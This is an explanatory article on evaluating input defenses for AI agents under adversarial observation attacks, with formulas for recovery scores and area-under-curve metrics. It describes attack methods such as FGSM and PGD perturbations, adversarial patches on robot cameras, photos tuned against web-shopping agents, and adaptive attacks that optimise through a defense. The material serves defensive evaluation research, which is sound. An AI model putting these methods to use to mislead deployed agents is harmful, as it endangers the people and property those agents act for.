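# Measuring how much an input defense recovers for an attacked agent, and testing the claim with adaptive attacks

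## Attacked observations and the defenses placed in front of an agent

An observation attack deliberately changes the data an AI agent receives about its surroundings to make the agent act badly. The agent may be a program that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen, a robot arm that steers by camera, or a shopping assistant that reads screenshots of web pages. The attacker alters only the agent's input, not its software, and the change is often too small for a person comparing the two images to notice. An input defense cleans, transforms or filters each observation before it reaches the agent. Evaluating a defense requires measuring how much of the lost performance it restores and how much of that benefit remains when the attacker designs the attack with the defense in mind.

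### The loop

Agent and environment go through the same loop at every step of a task. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark for attacks on simulated control agents, write it out as an algorithm. In plain words:

1. The environment produces an observation, x.
2. The attacker changes x into x̃, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. On steps the attacker skips, x̃ is simply x.
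3. The defense d transforms the result into x̂ = d(x̃).
4. The agent chooses an action from x̂ and, if it has a memory, updates the memory too.
5. The environment carries out the action, gives a reward and moves to a new state, which produces the next observation.

An episode is one run of the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The return is the usual measure of the agent's performance, but for tasks that an agent can only pass or fail, the measure is the success rate.

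The attacker alters the agent's observations but not the environment itself. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the distribution of the next true state as P(s′ | s, π(s̃)), where s is the true state, s̃ is the altered version the agent receives, and π is the policy, the agent's rule for turning observations into actions. The agent chooses its action based on s̃, but the action takes effect in s. In their driving example, the attack erases a pedestrian from the camera image, so the car drives on while the pedestrian is still on the crosswalk.

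An agent's mistake affects what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) drew two conclusions from this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. First, the attacker can choose when to strike, and an episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose. Second, damage has to be measured in lost reward, since many wrong actions don't reduce the reward. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move is harmless while the ball is far from the paddle but loses the point as the ball arrives. Their attacker therefore struck only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another, on the theory that the choice of action matters at those moments.

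Attacks on robots have physical consequences. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) pasted a small adversarial patch into the camera images of a simulated robot arm, let the arm act for two seconds, and then removed the patch. On a suite of long tasks, only 36.2% of episodes were still recoverable, compared with 89.9% after random action errors of the same size and duration. So the attack had pushed the arm and the objects around it into positions that random errors would mostly have avoided, and restoring clean images could not undo that.

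Memory gives an attack a second route to affect the agent. The agents in *ARB4WM* use world models, which keep a compact running estimate of the situation and combine it with each new image. A false observation corrupts that estimate, which then distorts how the agent interprets later, clean observations. The corruption can fade, however. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only every sixth frame, the agents did almost as well as under random noise, apparently because five clean frames in a row were enough to correct the estimate.

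### The perturbation budget

No defense could help if the attacker could replace the whole image, so every test sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. The budget usually caps the change to each pixel value, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. Pixel values in an ordinary digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a pixel value of 110 to anything from 102 to 118, and can change every other pixel value by up to 8 as well. People rarely notice this. With a budget of 64/255, the attacker can change the same value to anything from 46 to 174, and the change is plain to see. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used these two budgets as the "imperceptible" and "perceptible" tiers in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*.

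Other budgets limit the area the attacker can change. The patch in the robot experiment covered about 5% of the image, and the attacker could draw anything inside it. Lin, Hong and colleagues also capped the number of steps under attack. A limit on the total change, measured by the ℓ1 norm, lets the attacker alter a few pixels drastically. In Pong, the best use of such a budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

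A pixel budget is a convenient but rather poor proxy for the requirement that an attack go unnoticed. Sun and colleagues point out that even at 15/255, a standard attack adds visible noise to a street scene without removing the pedestrians. Their own attack uses an image generator to produce a clean-looking street with nobody in it. The result exceeds any reasonable pixel budget but is much harder to spot. A defense's test result therefore holds for the budget used in the test, and is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker under a different kind of limit.

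### One gradient step, and many

Random changes within the budget do very little. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) compared random noise with deliberate attacks on agents playing three Atari games, and the noise caused no significant drop in score. At a budget of 0.01 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), a deliberate attack took one Pong agent from a perfect 21 points to −21, the lowest possible score.

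Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Typical Atari agents receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so n is 28,224. If ε is 0.01 and every weight has size 0.1, the output moves by about 28. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.17. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

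The trick became the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y, the answer the attacker wants to prevent. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full budget, and our pixel of value 110 becomes 118 or 102.

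For a classifier, y is the correct label, but an agent has no correct label for each frame. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) instead used the action that the policy rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy usually picks well. The attack then pushes the agent away from its preferred action. On four Atari games, a budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so storing the picture as an 8-bit image would erase the change. An attacker could use a change this small only by altering the numbers after the image had been converted for the network.

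FGSM trusts the gradient at a single point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵏ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection: after each step it moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 110 and moves up each time reaches 118 after four steps. A fifth would take it to 120, and the projection puts it back at 118. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing the loss; descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

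Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether PGD finds nearly the worst possible change to an image or gets stuck on a weaker one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small-image classifiers with informative gradients. PGD may fail against a defense that scrambles the gradients without removing the weakness.

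An attack's loss can target the agent's estimate of its future reward instead of its action. Zhang and colleagues tried five losses on 80 pairings of agent and task. Lowering the reward estimate was the strongest attack in 32 pairings, more than any other loss, while pushing the agent's action away from the one it would choose on the clean observation was strongest in only 12. A defense tested only against the action loss may therefore look better than it should. All of these attacks pick the worst change for the current step. A learned adversary, which uses reinforcement learning to minimize the return of the whole episode, can do less damage now in order to do more later.

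### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the agent's model, including its architecture and weights, and can use it to compute gradients. A black-box attacker has to work from substitutes or from the agent's visible behavior. Huang and colleagues trained a separate policy for the same game, computed perturbations on it, and fed them to the target. The perturbations also harmed the target. The harm was smaller when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm, but still considerable in most games.

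A grey-box attacker knows the agent's model but not its defense. This case is realistic for web agents. The shopping agent that Lin and colleagues tested runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model. A seller could download it and tune a product photo against it before uploading the photo, without knowing what cleaning step the agent's operator applies.

In a paper on input defenses, "white-box" may or may not mean that the attacker knows the defense, so readers have to check. In *ARB4WM*, the attacker is white-box with respect to the agent, and a separate setting controls whether the attack also takes the defense into account. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who has the policy, every defense and the true state in real time.

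That switch distinguishes non-adaptive from adaptive attacks. In a non-adaptive test, the tester builds the attack against the undefended agent, using the gradient of L(x) in the loop above, and then tries it on the defended one. An adaptive attack targets the agent and its defense together, using the gradient of L(d(x)). Getting a usable gradient through d can be difficult because steps such as rounding don't have one.

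Lin and colleagues cite results from PRAC, an earlier attack on web-shop agents. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time against an agent running Qwen3-VL. JPEG compression cut that to 21.6%, but success rose to 53.3% when the attackers optimized through the compression. The compression still helped, but much less than in the first test.

### Input defenses that apply a fixed rule

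Most input defenses assume that the perturbation is more fragile than the image's content. Those that need little compute apply the same rule to every image and require no training.

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rewrites each block as a mix of patterns from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, the fine ones most heavily, which should remove faint, fine-grained changes. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested JPEG compression on classifiers at quality 75 out of 100. Rounding seems to explain only part of the defense's effect. Lin and colleagues predicted how much of each image the rounding would return to its clean value, and compared that with how often the agent still got the answer right under attack. The correlation was 0.19 on photographs with text and 0.26 on web-shop pages.

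Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, which removes isolated spikes and mostly preserves edges. Blurring uses the average, which also softens edges. Both can remove details the agent needs. One task in *ARB4WM* is balancing a thin pole on a cart, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing fails there because it also smears the pole.

Added noise is meant to mask the attacker's tuned pattern. It may not work well, because in a linear model random noise mostly cancels itself out and leaves the attacker's effect in place. Noise was the weakest of the three defenses in *ARB4WM*, behind JPEG and median filtering.

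Quantization reduces the number of values a pixel can take. Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 apart if evenly spaced. Our pixel of value 110 then rounds to 109, and still does after any change within the attacker's budget of 8. A pixel of value 125 also rounds to 109, but the attacker can raise it to 133, which rounds to 146, so quantization turns a change of 8 into a change of 37. Whether quantization helps depends on how many pixels lie near a boundary between levels, and an attacker who knows the levels can target those pixels.

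### Input defenses that learn what clean observations look like

A learned denoiser is a neural network trained to turn attacked observations back into clean ones. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, built one for simulated walking robots. They recorded normal observations, ran attacks on the recordings, and trained the network to recover the originals from the sequence so far. Using recordings let them collect training data without making the robots fall, and they left the robots' policy unchanged. The denoiser was trained on known kinds of attack, so it is unclear how well it handles new ones.

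Diffusion purifiers clean an attacked image with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise a little at a time until a clean image is left. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the method DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of random noise to the attacked image and then uses the model to remove it. The added noise swamps the perturbation, and the model rebuilds a plausible clean image from what is left. Plain noise injection lacks this second step, which repairs the damage from the added noise.

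It is hard to choose how much noise to add. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little fails to remove the perturbation and too much destroys the content. DiffPure uses one noise level for the whole image, while Divide-and-Conquer, a later purifier, adds more noise to the regions that draw most of a model's attention and less elsewhere. Because the noise is random, the same observation can come out differently each time, so some agents take a vote over several purified copies. Versions for control agents, such as DMBP and DP-DQN, use denoising to reconstruct the true state or to model what it might be. They worked well against pixel-budget attacks, even at large budgets. The attack by Sun and colleagues instead erases objects such as pedestrians. A purifier makes images more plausible, but an empty crosswalk is already plausible, so the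 attack got past these defenses and cut returns by more than half in various environments.

Some defenses use a detector to trigger a correction step only when an observation looks wrong. Xiong and colleagues place one in front of their denoiser. A second network reconstructs each observation, and if the reconstruction differs from the input by more than a threshold, the denoiser's output replaces the observation. Otherwise the agent receives the original, which protects its normal performance.

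*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) proposed a detector that corrects the agent's action instead of the image. It predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then compares how the agent rates its possible actions on the predicted frame and on the real one. If the ratings differ too much, the agent takes the action it would choose for the predicted frame. Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt this defense for Pong. Against FGSM, it restored the full 21 points. Against an attack that adds the same precomputed perturbation to every episode, the agent still lost every game with a score of −21. Both attacks had a budget of 0.01, but the recovery score, the share of lost performance that a defense restores, would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

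### From Atari to robots and web pages

The first work on adversarial examples concerned image classifiers. In February 2017, Huang and colleagues extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning, attacking trained policies at every frame of an Atari game. A month later, Lin and colleagues published a timed attack that did as much damage in five Atari games while attacking about a quarter as often. A second attack in the same paper steered agents into a state of the attacker's choosing more than 70% of the time. In May, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) examined whether retraining on noise or on FGSM perturbations made a Pong agent more resistant. For some years the targets remained mostly games and simulated bodies. By 2026 they included agents that shop on rendered web pages, where the attacker needs to control only one product photo, and robot policies that take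 a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests a defense for these robot policies against four kinds of adversarial patch. Under one of them, the success rate of the robot model OpenVLA was about 3% without the defense and 54% with it.

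## Computing how much lost performance a defense restores

The defense raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 3% to 54%, a gain of 51 percentage points, but the share of lost performance it restored depends on how often the robot succeeds without an attack. That share is almost 90% if the robot normally succeeds 60% of the time, but only 55% if it normally succeeds 95% of the time. An evaluator therefore also has to measure the agent's performance without an attack, and a complete test needs several more runs.

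### The runs an evaluator needs

| Run | Defense | Observation | What the evaluator gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | Unchanged | C, the agent's normal performance |
| Attacked | Off | Attack built against the agent | A, what the attack leaves |
| Noise control | Off | Random noise within the same budget | The damage from an untargeted change of this size |
| Defended, clean | On | Unchanged | The clean cost |
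| Defended, non-adaptive | On | Attack built against the agent alone | D, for the recovery score under non-adaptive attack |
| Defended, adaptive | On | Attack built against the agent and the defense | D, for the recovery score under adaptive attack |

Everything else should stay the same: the tasks, the number of episodes, the budget and the random seeds, which fix each episode's starting conditions. Otherwise, easier starting conditions could make a defense look better than it is.

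In the non-adaptive run, the attacker computes new perturbations rather than replaying stored images, because a defended agent acts differently from an undefended one and soon reaches situations that the undefended agent never saw, where the old perturbations no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues compute a new perturbation at each step from the current observation.

The noise control shows whether an attack does more damage than random noise at the same budget. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earned a return of 3,168 with clean observations and 2,915 with random noise at a budget of 0.075. The strongest of four attacks cut the return to 734 at the same budget, so noise alone accounts for about a tenth of the loss. If the attack had also left the return at about 2,900, a defense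 that restored the clean return would have shown only that it can clean up noise.

### The recovery score

*ARB4WM* defines the recovery score as

Rec = (D − A) / (C − A)

The score is the performance the agent regained with the defense divided by the performance it lost to the attack. A score of 0 means the defended agent performs the same under attack as the undefended one. A negative score means the defense made performance under attack worse, for example by blurring something the agent needed to see. A score of 1 means the defended agent under attack matches the undefended agent's performance on clean observations, and a score above 1 means it exceeds that performance.

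Adding the same number to all three returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the score. Scores can therefore be compared between a game scored from −21 to 21 and a task measured by success rate, although a score of 0.5 may matter much more in one than in the other.

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to four world-model agents of the Dreamer family, which train on episodes generated by the world model. The four (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) have the same basic structure and training budget, and differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. Ten of the benchmark's 20 tasks come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm presses buttons, closes windows and slides plates, and performance is measured by success rate. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies balance, walk and reach for targets for a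 score of up to 1,000. Without an attack, all four agents average at least 97% success on MetaWorld and between 859 and 943 on the Control Suite, so an attack can lower their performance a lot.

The attacks have five objectives:

- push the agent's distribution over actions away from the clean one;
- make its choice of action more random;
- lower its estimate of future reward;
- displace its memory;
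- widen the disagreement between what its memory predicts and what it infers from the new image.

Each objective has a one-step and a ten-step version, and every result is an average over 20 runs with different seeds. A full pass at one budget, with fixed attack timing and no defense, covers 4 × 20 × 5 × 2 = 800 combinations and takes 16,000 runs. Perhaps for this reason, the experiments with the three input defenses cover only eight of the 20 tasks.

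### A worked example

The detect-and-denoise defense of Xiong and colleagues can serve as an example because they published the returns needed for the calculation. One of their agents controls Hopper with a policy trained by the TD3 algorithm. The policy always outputs the same action for a given observation, which consists of 11 numbers describing the state of the body. In the "opposite attack", the attacker changes each number by at most 0.075 to move the action as far as possible from the one the agent would have chosen. The attacker doesn't know about the defense and attacks only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward is low, which suggests that the robot is in a vulnerable position.

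The clean return was 3,607. The attack cut it to 390, and the defense brought it back up to 2,219:

Rec = (2,219 − 390) / (3,607 − 390) = 1,829 / 3,217 ≈ 0.57

The same agent and defense score 0.89 against an attack on the agent's reward estimate, 0.76 against a learned adversary, and 0.84 against an attacker who uses a planner to pick harmful actions and then steers the agent toward them. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on examples of the opposite attack and the reward-estimate attack, but not on the other two. The lowest of the four scores came from the opposite attack, which the denoiser had trained on.

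They ran these four attacks on ten agents, made by giving each of five simulated bodies one policy trained with TD3 and another trained with PPO. The 40 recovery scores computed from the agents' returns have a median of 0.80 but range from 0.07 to 2.47.

### Small losses make the score unstable

The 2.47 comes from a PPO policy that controls Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, and has a clean return of 4,007. The table gives the policy's results under all four attacks.

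| Attack | Attacked | Defended | Lost (C − A) | Regained (D − A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 241 | 1,785 | 3,766 | 1,544 | 0.41 |
| Reward estimate | 3,510 | 4,737 | 497 | 1,227 | 2.47 |
| Learned adversary | −38 | 1,393 | 4,045 | 1,431 | 0.35 |
| Planner | 1,582 | 1,741 | 2,425 | 159 | 0.07 |
| All four, pooled | | | 10,733 | 4,361 | 0.41 |

The attack on the reward estimate had little effect, lowering the robot's return by only 497 points. With the defense, the attacked robot earned 730 points more than the undefended robot does on clean observations. The defense doesn't improve the robot's walking in general, since the return on clean observations was 3,980 with the defense, slightly lower than without it. Chance variation between runs could explain much of the surplus. The score for this attack raises the mean of the four scores to 0.82, although the other three are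 0.41 or lower.

A small loss can also produce an alarming negative score. Take an agent with a clean return of 900. At a small budget, the attack leaves it with 890, and the defended agent gets 870. At a large budget, the attack leaves 300 and the defended agent gets 600. The scores are

(870 − 890) / (900 − 890) = −2.0

(600 − 300) / (900 − 300) = 0.5

and their mean is −0.75. Someone who saw only the mean would throw the defense away, although it cost 20 points in one case and won back 300 in the other.

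The score is sensitive to measurement error when the loss, C − A, is small, because any error in the measured defended return is divided by that loss. An error of 20 points moves the score by 2 when the loss is 10, but by only 0.03 when the loss is 600. When the attack budget is zero, there is no loss and the score is undefined.

Pooling the cases avoids most of this. The evaluator divides the total performance the defense restored by the total lost to the attacks, which gives (−20 + 300) / (10 + 600) ≈ 0.46. This equals the mean of the separate scores weighted by each case's loss. Zhang and colleagues instead average the separate scores over budgets, objectives, optimizers, tasks and agents, so a few cases with tiny losses could distort their means.

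Pooling lets cases with large losses dominate the result, so a defense that does slight harm at small budgets can still look good overall. Tasks with large returns dominate too. HalfCheetah, another of the simulated bodies, earns nearly 10,000, so it would count for far more than Hopper in a pool of raw returns. It is safer to pool within a task, or to put all tasks on a common scale first. An evaluator can also set a minimum loss before the test, say 10% of the clean return, and for cases that lose less than that, report only the returns.

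### The reference points behind the score

The undefended attacked return, A, depends on how good the tester's attack is. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the 2020 paper with the noise control, the weakest of the four attacks left Hopper with a return of 1,799 and the strongest with 734. A defense that held the return at 2,500 in both cases would score 0.51 if A came from the weakest attack and 0.73 if it came from the strongest. In practice, a weaker attack would probably also leave the defended robot with a higher return, so the score could move either way. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the attacks did similar damage to the undefended agents, and readers can't check this unless both papers report A.

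An input defense doesn't change the agent, so the clean, attacked and defended runs all use the same policy. Retraining replaces the policy, so the recovery score depends on which agent's clean score is the baseline. Tekgul and colleagues tested a retraining defense on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The original agent scored 34 on clean observations and 0 under FGSM at a budget of 0.01. The retrained agent scored 30 with or without the attack. Its recovery score is 1 against its own clean score of 30, because the attack no longer lowers its performance, but 0.88 against the original agent's 34. Both scores are correct, but only the 0.88 includes the four points lost to retraining.

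Dividing a retrained agent's return under attack by its own clean return can make a useless agent look robust. One of the Hopper agents in the 2020 paper trained under constant attack and hardly learned to move. It earned 6.1 on clean observations and 3.6 under the strongest attack, so it kept 59% of its clean performance. The ordinary agent kept only 23%, but it still earned 734. Using the ordinary agent's returns as C and A gives the retrained agent a fairer recovery score of −0.30.

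The choice of clean reference also matters for input defenses. For the TD3 agent on HalfCheetah, the opposite attack cut the return to 1,770, and the defense of Xiong and colleagues restored it to 8,946. The recovery score is 0.89 against the undefended clean return of 9,790 and 1.00 against the defended clean return of 8,935. The defense removed the whole effect of the attack, and the 0.11 missing from the first score is performance the agent loses to the defense even without an attack. *ARB4WM* uses the undefended clean return, which seems the better default because the operator's alternative is to run the agent without the defense.

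### Averages over tasks, agents and attacks

Across the eight tasks in Zhang and colleagues' defense experiments, average recovery was highest on Plate Slide Back and lowest on Cartpole Balance. In Plate Slide Back, a robot arm slides a plate to a goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate, table and goal remain recognizable after compression or filtering, and that the arm can work from their rough positions. Cartpole Balance leaves little room for error, and smoothing can smear the pole, so the filter may do as much harm as the attack. An average over the eight tasks describes neither result, so someone who wants to protect a balancing robot would learn more from the Cartpole Balance result alone.

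Averages over agents can mislead in the same way, because a filter that helps one agent can harm a similar one on the same tasks. The input defenses had negative recovery on Dreamer-Pro, the least robust of the four agents, while R2-Dreamer ranked best overall, partly because of its recovery with the defenses. Dreamer-Pro learns by assigning images to a set of prototypes, and Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute its negative recovery to filters pushing images from one prototype to another.

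An average over attacks also assumes an oddly obliging attacker, one who picks attacks at random. The defense of Xiong and colleagues scored 0.95, 0.20, 0.78 and 0.96 against the four attacks on Ant, a four-legged robot, with a PPO policy. The mean is 0.73. But an attacker who could try all four would settle on the attack on the reward estimate, which held the defended robot to 1,042. The undefended robot did worst under the opposite attack, with −351. Taking the lowest return in each condition gives

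(1,042 + 351) / (5,698 + 351) ≈ 0.23

This version compares two different attacks because a sensible attacker would switch once the defense was in place. It still assumes that the attacker builds each attack without considering the defense. The 0.23 figure is the more useful one for an operator who expects a determined attacker.

### Harm that the return does not record

The recovery score assumes that an attack lowers the return. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail. In its Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries, and a separate safety cost counts the times it crosses a boundary or breaks the speed limit. Without an attack, the trained car had a return of 561 and a cost of 0.16. An attack designed to raise the cost increased it to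 184 and also raised the return to 625, because a car that ignores the speed limit collects more reward.

Now C − A is −64, which makes the score meaningless. A defended car that stood still and earned nothing would score (0 − 625) / (561 − 625) ≈ 9.8. Computing the score from the safety cost fixes this, and the same formula works because both differences switch sign. A defense that reduced the cost to 10 would score (10 − 184) / (0.16 − 184) ≈ 0.95.

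The choice of attack also affects this calculation. Liu and colleagues tried another attack that changes the car's actions as much as possible at risky moments. It left the return at 559 and the cost at 3.7, so a tester who used only that attack would have found almost nothing to defend against.

### Raw return and the share of clean return kept

Raw returns are the most informative result an evaluator can publish, but readers who don't know the task can't learn much from them. For example, a return of 2,219 is mediocre for Hopper but would be terrible for HalfCheetah.

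Many papers therefore report the share of clean return that the defended agent keeps, D / C. This share is easy to understand and works when a return of zero means total failure. It doesn't work in Pong, where total failure is −21 and a perfect return is 21. Tekgul and colleagues also tested the frame-predicting defense against a second precomputed perturbation, again at a budget of 0.01. The undefended agent finished at −21 and the defended one at 0.7, which is 3% of its clean return of 21. But the defense took the agent from losing every point to playing about even, and its recovery score is (0.7 + 21) / (21 + 21) ≈ 0.52.

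The share kept also leaves out A, so an agent that keeps 95% of its clean return may have an excellent defense or may have faced an attack that would have done no harm even without the defense.

Some papers instead report the ratio of defended to attacked return, which can be very large when the attacked return is close to zero. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) lists a 4.2-fold improvement on the Atari game Breakout, where the return rose from 1.5 to 6.3. The same agent earned 96.8 on clean observations.

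### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy comes from image classification, where every image has a correct label. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is how often it chooses the action it would have chosen on the clean observation. Estimating this rate takes fewer episodes than estimating the return, because every frame supplies a data point, but the rate gives all decisions equal weight.

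The experiments of Bykovets and colleagues show how much this can differ from the return. Their defense works inside the agent's network instead of on the image. A module learns to map which parts of the image matter for the decision, and the defense uses that map to suppress the rest. They attacked every frame of three Atari games at a budget of 0.05, with an attacker that didn't know about the defense. The last column below is the recovery score computed from their returns.

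| Game | Original action restored | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 36% | 96.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.05 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 22% | 1,826 | 253 | 687 | 0.28 |
| Space Invaders | 3% | 734.5 | 42 | 170 | 0.18 |

The defense restores the agent's original action most often in Breakout, yet it recovers the least return there. Each result is an average over only ten episodes and the returns varied a lot, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but the mismatch is large. A likely reason is that a Breakout player loses a life with every missed ball, so moving the paddle correctly a third of the time doesn't help much if the ball arrives during the other two thirds. In Space Invaders, several actions may be about equally good at a given moment, so failing to restore the original one may not reduce the return.

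The attack success rate measures the result from the attacker's side, and its meaning depends on what counts as success. Bykovets and colleagues count a success in every frame where the attack changes the agent's preferred action. By that standard, the attack succeeded 93% of the time in Breakout and 100% in Ms. Pac-Man. But it reduced the undefended agent's return more in Breakout, where the agent kept less than 2% of its clean return, than in Ms. Pac-Man, where it kept 14%.

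An attack on a web agent usually counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as buying a certain product. When JPEG compression cut the success rate of the web-shop attack, the agents may have gone back to buying the right product, bought a different wrong product, or bought nothing. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measuring how often the agents completed the user's task.

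### Return across a range of budgets

All the numbers so far are for a single attack budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy and attack success against the budget, up to a budget large enough that the attack always succeeds. For an agent, the plot should show return against the budget and continue until the return reaches its lowest possible value.

*ARB4WM* condenses each curve into one number, the normalized area under the curve, or nAUC. The tester measures the return R at budgets ε₀, ε₁, …, ε_K, joins the points with straight lines and computes the area underneath:

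AUC = Σₖ ½ · [R(εₖ) + R(εₖ₊₁)] · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)

nAUC = AUC / [(ε_K − ε₀) · S]

S is the task's maximum score, which is 1,000 for the DeepMind Control Suite and 1 for MetaWorld's success rates. An agent that reached the maximum score at every budget would have an nAUC of 1.

Suppose that two agents face attack budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The first agent's returns are 900, 600, 300 and 0, and the second's are 900, 900, 0 and 0. The area under each curve is 54, so both have an nAUC of 54 / 120 = 0.45. But the second agent does better at 0.04 and worse at 0.08, so the choice between them depends on the attacker's budget, which the area doesn't show. Ranking them at a single budget is no safer, because the order changes where the curves cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes the same problem among image classifiers, and also plots the best result that any of the models achieves at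 each budget. An evaluator comparing several input defenses could make the same kind of plot to see which defense is best at each budget.

nAUC also depends on the range the tester chooses. If these two agents were tested up to 0.16, where both would still earn nothing, their nAUC would fall to 0.34.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure "clean-normalized", but they divide by the fixed scale S, not by each agent's own clean return. Dreamer-Pro averages 859 on the Control Suite without an attack, so its nAUC there would be only 0.86 even if attacks had no effect on it. Dreamer's would be 0.94. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that, for this reason, areas under the curve can't be compared fairly between models with different clean accuracy. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already proposed rescaling classifiers' accuracies so that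 every model's curve starts at 1. Doing the same for agents brings back the problem of the Hopper that hardly moves and so has little performance to lose.

The *ARB4WM* averages include random noise as a sixth attack. Without it, R2-Dreamer's average nAUC on MetaWorld drops from 0.61 to 0.56.

The area can also be used to compute a recovery score pooled over all budgets. The evaluator draws the undefended and defended curves and a horizontal line at the undefended clean return, then divides the area between the two curves by the area between the line and the undefended curve. The smallest budgets, where the attack barely lowers the return, have almost no influence on this score.

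### What to report together

An evaluation should first report the returns from all six runs, for each task, attack and budget, with the number of episodes and the spread. Readers can compute the recovery score, the share kept and the area from these returns, but can't work out the returns from any one of those numbers.

A recovery score for each task, pooled over budgets, belongs next to them, along with the lowest defended return under any of the attacks. If there is room for only one overall average, the worst task's result should appear beside it. A plot of return against budget takes little space and shows the return at each budget, which nAUC leaves out.

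If a task has safety limits, the evaluation should report violations in a separate column, with their own recovery score. For web agents, it should report both the attack success rate and how often the agent completes the user's task. Robust accuracy is most useful for diagnosis. If a defense restores most decisions but little of the return, as in Breakout, the next step is to find out which decisions are still wrong.

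## Measuring recovery after the attack stops

The recovery score compares returns while an attack is running. Recovery can also mean that an agent goes back to normal after the attack ends, and a defense that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. A filter might restore none of the lost return during an attack, yet the agent could be back to normal five frames after the attack stops. Another defense might restore most of the return during the attack but leave the agent slightly off course for the rest of the episode.

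The distinction matters most for agents with memory, because a corrupted estimate can outlast the attack. An agent that acts only on the current observation has accurate information again as soon as it receives a clean one, though the attack may have left it in a bad position.

### How an old perturbation reaches a new action

Zhang and colleagues describe the route through memory with a linear approximation. Their agents encode each image, use the result to update the memory, and choose an action from the updated memory. For small perturbations, the change in the agent's output at step t is roughly

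Δuₜ ≈ Σ_{k≤t} J_H · (Aₜ · Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁) · Bₖ · J_E · δₖ

The perturbation at step k is δₖ. The other symbols are matrices of derivatives, each giving how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. J_E turns the perturbation into a change in the encoded image, and Bₖ turns that into a change in the memory. Each A carries the change from one memory state to the next, and J_H turns the change remaining in memory into a change in the action. The sum adds the contributions of all attacked frames so far.

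The product of the A terms determines how long an old perturbation affects the agent's memory. If each memory update keeps 80% of the existing error, 33% remains after five clean frames and 11% after ten. If each update instead enlarges the error by 5%, the error is 63% larger after ten. A real agent's memory holds many numbers, so some errors can fade while others grow.

The formula leaves out the environment, where a wrong action also changes what the agent observes next.

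### Choosing which frames to attack

Zhang and colleagues use four schedules:

- Attacking every frame measures the damage under constant pressure, but leaves no clean period in which to observe recovery.
- Attacking only the first half of the episode leaves the second half for recovery.
- Attacking only the second half tests an agent that already has an accurate memory and a good position.
- Attacking every nth frame leaves n − 1 clean frames between attacks, and shows how often an attacker has to strike to keep the agent off balance.

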